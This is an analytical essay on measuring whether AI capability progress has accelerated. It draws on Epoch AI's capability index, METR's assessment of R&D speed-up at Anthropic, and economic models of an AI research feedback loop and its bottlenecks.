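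Benchmarks of equal difficulty can still differ in steepness. Epoch AI gives the example of two on which a model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50%:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

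A single score doesn't show which tasks a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The scores also change after publication, because all results are fitted together and each new one can shift the scores of older models.

### The break of April 2024

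Epoch AI first looked for a trend break in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a record on release. Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a kink to these 17 points, tried 5,000 dates for the kink, and got the best fit on 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon would have doubled every 7.2 months and then every 3.9, close to METR's own figures of seven and four. (The agreement is not independent evidence, because the conversion comes from METR's data.)

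Resampling the data gave wide 90% ranges. The later slope was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the kink fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

Epoch AI compared the kinked line only with a straight line and left tests of smooth acceleration for later work. The table adds a parabola, fitted to the same 17 points and scored with the same formulas.

| Curve | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
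| Parabola | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Two lines that meet | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. The odds favor the kink over the single line by 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC, but over the parabola by only about 3.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. The data therefore support some acceleration reasonably well but provide only weak evidence that it was sudden.

The oldest scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI normally leaves out models from before 2023, which have few benchmark results, but it relaxed its rules to lengthen this series. Four of the 17 record-setting models come from the 14 weeks up to mid-March 2022, when the record rose from 104 to 119. GPT-3.5, the model that scored 119, has a range of 104 to 122. The record then took almost two years to rise another eight points. The slope of 8.3 therefore averages a rapid rise and a much slower one, and the rapid rise may be mostly measurement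 error. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, though it says its conclusions barely change without them.

### A separate line for reasoning models

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. If they caused the speed-up, the estimated date of the break is too early.

The requirement that the two lines meet could explain this. Using scores from September 2026, Epoch AI dropped the requirement and fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other rises 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher on the day o1-mini appeared, so there was a jump as well as a change of slope. If the lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. A method that allows a change of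 slope but no jump would therefore put the break months before the first reasoning model.

However, progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Over the next 12 months the record for non-reasoning models rose 11 points to 137.6, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. The line with a slope of 6 averages the flat year and the steep one. The flat year may be partly an error, since GPT-4's 90% range runs from 121 to 130. But if the scores are even roughly right, part of the acceleration began before reasoning models and needs another explanation.

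Epoch AI treats the division as rough. The label "reasoning" covers three changes that happened over the same few months. Companies began to use more computing power to run each model and more reinforcement learning to train it, and models began to write out their reasoning.

### Eight curves on four metrics

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI set out to test smooth curves as well as breaks. It used four metrics:

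- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which it built from individual questions in several competitions and benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools

It fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the metric and t is the number of years since the series began.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
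|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | one jump and one change |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
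| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

These names describe each curve's shape on the metric's own scale. METR's horizons are already in logarithms, so a straight line there is exponential growth in hours, and the curve labelled exponential is a double exponential. The list omits the feedback equation's hyperbola. On a logarithmic scale, that hyperbola would be a − b·ln(t* − t), which climbs much more gently near its end than Epoch AI's hyperbolic curve, b/(t₀ − t). A poor score for Epoch AI's curve would therefore be little evidence against the usual feedback model. None of the smooth curves can bend downward, so the comparison can detect a gradual acceleration but not a gradual slowdown.

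Epoch AI ranked the curves mainly by how well they forecast the next six months, using expanding-window cross-validation.

| Metric | First forecast uses data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | acceleration |
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | single line fits best |

Across the three metrics that accelerated, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smooth accelerating curves also predicted well on each metric, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The main findings were the same in all four versions of each series, including the one limited to record-setting models.

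The ranking is less informative about the future than the amount of testing suggests. For the ECI, the forecasts cover only the 22 months from June 2024 to April 2026. That is fewer than four separate six-month periods, and reasoning models arrived in the first. A curve's score depends heavily on how well it fits the jump that came with them. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since a forecaster in autumn 2024 could not have known that the new models would need a separate trend line.

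WeirdML V2 shows no clear acceleration, which fits poorly with the view that all of AI sped up at once. Epoch AI suggests one explanation is that companies had not trained models to work under the benchmark's tight limits. It also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily have gone undetected.

### Two futures from one past

A single steady trend does not fit the first three metrics. Companies may have found a better way to train models, which raised the pace once and was followed by steady progress, or the pace may have been rising all along and may keep rising.

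A change of slope and a smooth curve give different forecasts when fitted to the ECI's record-setters up to March 2026. A line through the reasoning models rises 13.4 points a year. A parabola through every record-setter since GPT-4 rises at under 4 points a year in March 2023 and 21 points a year in March 2026. At the start of 2028, the line reaches 182 and the parabola 207. If 5 points still equal a doubling of task length, AI systems on the parabola would by then complete tasks 32 times as long as systems on the line would.

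Knowing the cause would help more than another goodness-of-fit score. A new training method is a one-off discovery and doesn't imply that a second will follow. But companies can keep putting more computing power into a new method for years, which might raise the pace of progress gradually until money or chips run short.

The timing of the acceleration counts against AI's help with research as the cause. That help should have had a small effect at first and a larger one as the models became more useful, but the acceleration came in 2024, before AI contributed much to AI research. Even in 2025, the measured speed-up of software research was far below what *AI 2027* had predicted. The break is therefore good evidence that the pace of AI progress can double, but little evidence for the research feedback loop. A loop that started later would have to produce a second acceleration.

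### Mathematics, code and shared errors

The three metrics that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming. These subjects are easy targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. But a computer can also score WeirdML V2, which showed no speed-up, so checkability can't be the whole explanation, and which tasks companies train for probably matters more.

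Models with high ECI scores can also fall short at office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

Agreement among the three metrics is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same models. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also feeds into both the ECI and the mathematics index, so a company that trained its models to do well on such problems would raise both.

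Benchmark scores near 100% also measure capability imprecisely, because a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in capability. In a simplified model, *a benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest part of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score on its own would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) shows that the choice of replacement affects the resulting ECI. The newest models have the most near-perfect scores, so these errors fall mainly at the end of the series, where they can most easily look like acceleration or hide it.

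### The scores since April 2026

The line and the parabola fitted to models up to March 2026 can be compared with what came next.

| Date in 2026 | Record ECI | Line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 159.4 | 162.5 |
| 9 June | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 161.1 | 165.3 |
| 13 August | 162.5 (no new record) | 163.5 | 169.3 |
| 9 November | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 166.7 | 175.1 |

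The parabola was seven points too high in August, so anyone checking then would have concluded that the acceleration was over, but by November the line was seven points too low. Epoch AI's own trend, which includes the April and June models, gave about 168 for early November, with a 90% range that ended at 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 is right at the top of that range.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the new record in *The Epoch Brief*, where they mentioned AI's possible contribution to AI research but called the score "just one data point". Epoch had also just switched to a Bayesian scoring model, which gives better-justified uncertainty ranges (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, but individual scores can move more. Lee had put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6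 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by 11 November its score was 169. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, removing it would reduce the score's distance from the line by about two-fifths.

Even with that allowance, the November score favours the parabola over the line. It is much weaker evidence for a smooth curve over another break, because a second improvement in training would also lift one model well above the old trend. So would the 2024 improvement if it had reached Anthropic late, as nostalgebraist suggested in November on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024).

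The next few records should be more informative. The parabola reaches 192 by July 2027. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump and the old slope has resumed, the record will be about 183 by then. If its score was mostly luck, the original line gives 175.

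## The measured acceleration at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it chose not to release to the public. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of its earlier models had risen along a straight line. Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

### One new model, two slopes

Anthropic measured the change of pace by fitting trends whose slope changes at the release of an earlier model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, compares two of the results.

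| Break placed at | Old slope (points a year) | New slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The old slope hardly changes, because it is fitted to many models. The new slope depends mostly on Mythos Preview's score and on which model the line starts from. If the line starts from Opus 4.6, it spans only two months, so one extra point on Mythos Preview's score would add roughly 6 points a year to the slope. If it starts from Opus 4.5, it spans four and a half months, and the same extra point would add fewer than 3 points a year.

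Drawing a straight line between two models' scores is a cruder method and gives yet another answer. The essay estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The line between them rises 48 points a year, three times the old pace.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of ratio. The essay applied both published ratios to a time horizon that had been doubling every three months, and got new doubling times of 1.6 and 0.7 months. At those rates, the time horizon would grow about 170-fold or more than 100,000-fold in a year. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models, longer than either.

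Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line, so the Opus models alone showed no acceleration that spring. Anthropic denied that AI had caused the jump in Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time, but it kept the details secret.

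### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Seven months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much more evidence. METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators at the company between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

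Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI scores.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around it | 1.5–2.8 |
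| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. These assumptions affect the shape of the scale and therefore the shape of the trend. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

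The baseline is also open to question. Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like a speed-up. The baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Its private report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the pace is above or below 2.

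After reviewing the data on training compute, METR said it was confident that compute had not started growing faster, which would rule out faster compute growth as a cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the shares simply add up, the pace without AI assistance would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level.

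The interviews partly support this. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and the help METR measured was mostly to human researchers.

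Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The missing evidence might strengthen METR's case but wouldn't necessarily settle it, because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

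### One doubling per company

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that coding agents were the reason. On the public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's pace doubled only in late 2025. Each company's scores rose roughly linearly both before and after its speedup.

On this account, the industry-wide break described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* was really OpenAI's break, because OpenAI's models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models improved slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and again after both had. Anthropic caught up and started setting the records itself. The leading models are not improving four times as fast as in 2023, as they would be if their pace had doubled twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, since the agents of 2024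 were too weak. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both companies' doublings, and that it reached Anthropic a year later.

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the skill that the first stage of training teaches, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the pace of the leading models before 2024, a 22-point gain would have taken more than two and a half years.

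METR's finding about compute does not refute this explanation, because a company can move computing power from the first stage of training to reinforcement learning while the total stays on its old trend. METR saw how much computing power went to each kind of training, so it could probably judge whether this had happened, but readers can't. METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025 fits nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began, but METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what sustained it a year later.

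OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so if agents explain most of Anthropic's doubling, OpenAI should have sped up a second time in 2026. Nostalgebraist sees only one break in OpenAI's scores, which is evidence against that explanation, although the public data are sparse and exclude OpenAI's unreleased models. If reinforcement learning explains the doubling instead, Anthropic would have to have been late in scaling it up rather than in adopting it, because it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025.

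### A jump and a milder bend

Mythos belongs to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than Opus. A reader commenting on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that a company that introduces a larger tier gets a gain it can't repeat until it builds an even larger one. Opus 4.7 returned to the earlier trend in April, which fitted this explanation well.

If Mythos had been only a one-time jump, later models would have risen parallel to the old trend. Mythos Preview was about 5 points above the old line in April, based on scores read off the graph, so the leading model would still have been about 5 points above it in October. On METR's fitted trend, which rises about 29 points a year, the gap in October was closer to 14 points. The newer unreleased models account for the wider gap, and METR took them as a sign of a lasting change in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating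 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that someone who looked only at public models could have argued for a one-time jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Including the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The acceleration may still include a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, and found that it matched the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mythos can't have helped to build models that were nearly finished when it arrived, so in another version the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, to 1.69 times the old one. Including the jump therefore reduces the estimated change of slope from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.7, a small correction compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

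dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the graph contains fewer independent points than it seems to. A third refit leaves out the Mythos tier altogether and finds the Opus models rising almost 35 points a year, faster than the larger models. That can't last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay's partial explanation is that Anthropic trains Opus models on Mythos's output, so they are catching up. Someone who fitted a trend only to recent Opus models would mistake this catching up for a faster pace of research.

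### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

Cotra measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, the whole speed-up must have come from algorithms. If compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range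 of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Better algorithms take both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard one in economics, with equal weights:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^½ · E^½

where L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments. If E stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.

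The last step accounts for research getting harder, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Because the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, this requires about ten times the labour the staff could supply without AI. That would be like giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

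The equal weights strongly affect the answer. The table repeats all but the last step of the calculation for other weights and for METR's range of speed-ups, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up and that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour, weight ⅔ | Labour, weight ½ | Labour, weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.6× | 4× |
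| 2× | 3× | 5× | 9× | 27× |
| 3× | 5× | 11× | 25× | 125× |

Informed people disagree by about this much. In an informal poll in April, Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by raising productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, about 40-fold, which corresponds to a weight slightly below ⅓. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calculated that a true 4-fold uplift would already speed up progress 1.75 times, which corresponds to a weight of about ⅔.

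By October the staff's average answer had risen to 12-fold, for the most capable internal model. Cotra notes that this closely matches the calculated tenfold. But a 12-fold uplift gives an overall pace of about 1.5 with Anthropic's weight and about 3 with Greenblatt's, so the poll is consistent with almost any value in METR's range. The polls are also weak evidence. The 130 respondents in April chose to take part, and in October staff voted with emoji. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that Anthropic would be indifferent between its AI systems and staff who did everything, meetings included, at four times the speed.

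Cotra then considers what happens if the speed-up compounds. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR's assessment does not contradict this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

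By Cotra's own argument, research gets harder, so a growing uplift may only maintain the current pace. The extrapolation needs progress to compound, which requires the uplift to grow faster than research gets harder. A single estimate of tenfold labour in October 2026 doesn't show how fast the uplift is growing. The two polls suggest that it tripled in six months, but they are poor evidence for a forecast this dramatic.

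### Why a third slope is needed

METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's pace rose, and reasonable evidence that AI is now one of the causes. Two slopes cannot show that the pace is still rising, because two straight lines on an index that tracks the logarithm of task length describe one exponential followed by a faster one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise considers the faster pace only moderate evidence for a loop that keeps accelerating.

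Two slopes are still enough to calculate when a hyperbola would reach infinity, because their ratio and the time between them determine the date. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about 15½ months apart. For each ratio in METR's range, the table shows that date and how much the index would rise in the six months to the end of April 2027, compared with the rise if the new pace held steady.

| New pace relative to old | Infinite in | Rise by end of April 2027, relative to steady pace |
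|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | August 2030 | 1.2× |
| 2× | August 2027 | 2.8× |
| 3× | December 2026 | infinite |

Any two rising slopes produce such a date, whatever caused the rise, and leave no data to test whether the curve is a hyperbola, so these dates are not forecasts. A third slope would provide that test. With a ratio of 2, the hyperbola requires a rise of about 41 points by the end of April, compared with 14 or 15 at a steady pace. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges about 3 to 7 points wide for leading models on its public index, and errors of that size could not hide the difference. With a ratio of 1.3, the hyperbola would be only about 3 points above the steady line, and a single model's score would not be enough to distinguish them.

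The scores since October 2025 show no clear third slope yet. Anthropic's estimate in April, with the break at Opus 4.5, was 28.8 points a year, and METR's trend in November was still about 29. If the pace were rising steadily, the later figure should be somewhat higher, but the jump at Mythos Preview inflated the earlier one, so the comparison is weak. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double the old pace. That would be a third slope, but dprkay also says the whole pattern may be noise.

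Later measurements may be less reliable. Anthropic's models are nearing full marks on many of its benchmarks, so new ones will have to replace them. Designers choose the difficulty of new tests with the latest models in mind, and dprkay suspects that this tends to make the index rise in straight lines. If so, the AECI could miss a real acceleration.

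## Estimating the strength of the feedback loop directly

Researchers can estimate the strength of the feedback loop from its parts before the capability curve visibly bends. Economists already estimate how much progress a field gets from extra research and how quickly further progress gets harder. Together, these determine whether progress would keep speeding up if AI did its own research.

### The condition for acceleration

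The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the pace of improvement. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it at half the old percentage rate.

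With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback exponent is 1 − β. That is below 1, so percentage growth slows down. But if AI supplies all the labour, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then L = C·A, where C is a fixed amount of computing power, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β because ideas become harder to find.

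The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses a ratio of 1.25, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32. If the first doubling takes four months, efficiency becomes infinite after about 74 months. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, the ratio is the same, but this takes only 31 months.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

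If efficiency (A) and research effort (L) both grow at steady rates, the returns ratio (λ/β) equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is because the growth rate of A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful methods to five kinds of software. Their best data were 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of test runs per day and estimated a ratio of 0.83. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. For each of the other four kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers and combined with broad prior assumptions.

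*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and lists four from 2025: one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
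| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
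| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only two of the ranges lie entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The estimates also overlap in subject and source, since three concern computer vision and *GATE* took its 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues.

The ranges tend to include 1 because most central estimates are close to it and the errors are large. An estimate of 1.07 would have to be accurate to within about 7% to show that the loop accelerates. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples every year, as the paper assumes, those figures imply ratios from 0.37 to 2.1.

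The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. Tadepalli counts staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power used for experiments, and put the growth of both at about threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth by that faster rate lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.84, which would mean the loop fizzles out.

Ord considers this a general problem. Near the border, small differences in the parameters completely change how the loop behaves, and measurements of AI progress are rough. If the measured values are anywhere near the border, he expects it to be extremely hard to tell from data which kind of growth will follow. He suggests also watching whether the returns are rising or falling.

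### What steady growth conceals

Suppose that research effort and efficiency both double every year. The ratio of λ to β is then 1, but both could be 1 or both could be 0.1, and the past data would look the same. The difference would show only if effort departed from its trend. For example, if hiring stopped, efficiency's growth rate would halve by the time efficiency had doubled again if both parameters were 1, but would fall by only 7% if both were 0.1.

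When two inputs to a regression move together too closely, their effects can't be separated, a problem called multicollinearity. Erdil and colleagues found a severe case in American data, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of these data provide only about as much information as three independent points. The data could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that research caused the progress, which two steady trends cannot confirm. The chess data are better because effort and progress moved less closely together, and these data do show a statistically significant effect of effort.

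The recent jump in AI labour at Anthropic could therefore be more informative than many years of steady growth. In the model, extra labour raises the pace at once, by an amount that depends on λ. If labour then stays constant, the pace falls at a rate that depends on β. But using this requires knowing how much labour AI added, and the published evidence for that is mostly staff polls.

### Human work and experiments as bottlenecks

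The condition above assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do, and finds that two things must happen for progress to keep accelerating. Efficiency must improve fast enough, which is the condition above, because otherwise the company spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. The share of tasks that need people must also shrink fast enough, or those tasks will limit overall progress.

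Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share shrinks by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The second ratio is 3.45, well above 1, but its 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust finding. The 60% figure is less secure because it comes from 96 tasks that METR did not choose to represent AI research.

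Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which also need computing power. If researchers can replace large experiments with better ideas and well-designed small experiments, much more AI labour could speed up research even with a fixed number of chips. But if every idea needs a large experiment, the extra labour will mostly be idle until computing time is available.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labour can replace research compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It infers the elasticity of substitution from how the companies changed their mix of staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of zero means the two must be used in fixed proportions, while a value above 1 means labour can easily replace compute.

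| What researchers need besides labour | Elasticity | Standard error | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour can replace compute |
| Experiments near the size of the leading models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour cannot replace experiments |

(A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

Data from the same companies produce opposite results because the two versions define the price of research differently. A unit of computing power became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, which looks as if they were substituting computing power for labor. But the leading models grew so fast that a single experiment at nearly full size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

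The data can hardly distinguish between these versions. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of full-size experiments a company could run each year, which is the quantity the second version is about. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years could invalidate both. The first result is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89).

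The choice affects the condition for an explosion:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with equal weights on labour and compute | λ/β above 2 |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Cotra used the formula in the middle row for Anthropic. Of the central estimates above, only the one for logic solvers exceeds 2. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion without any help from AI.

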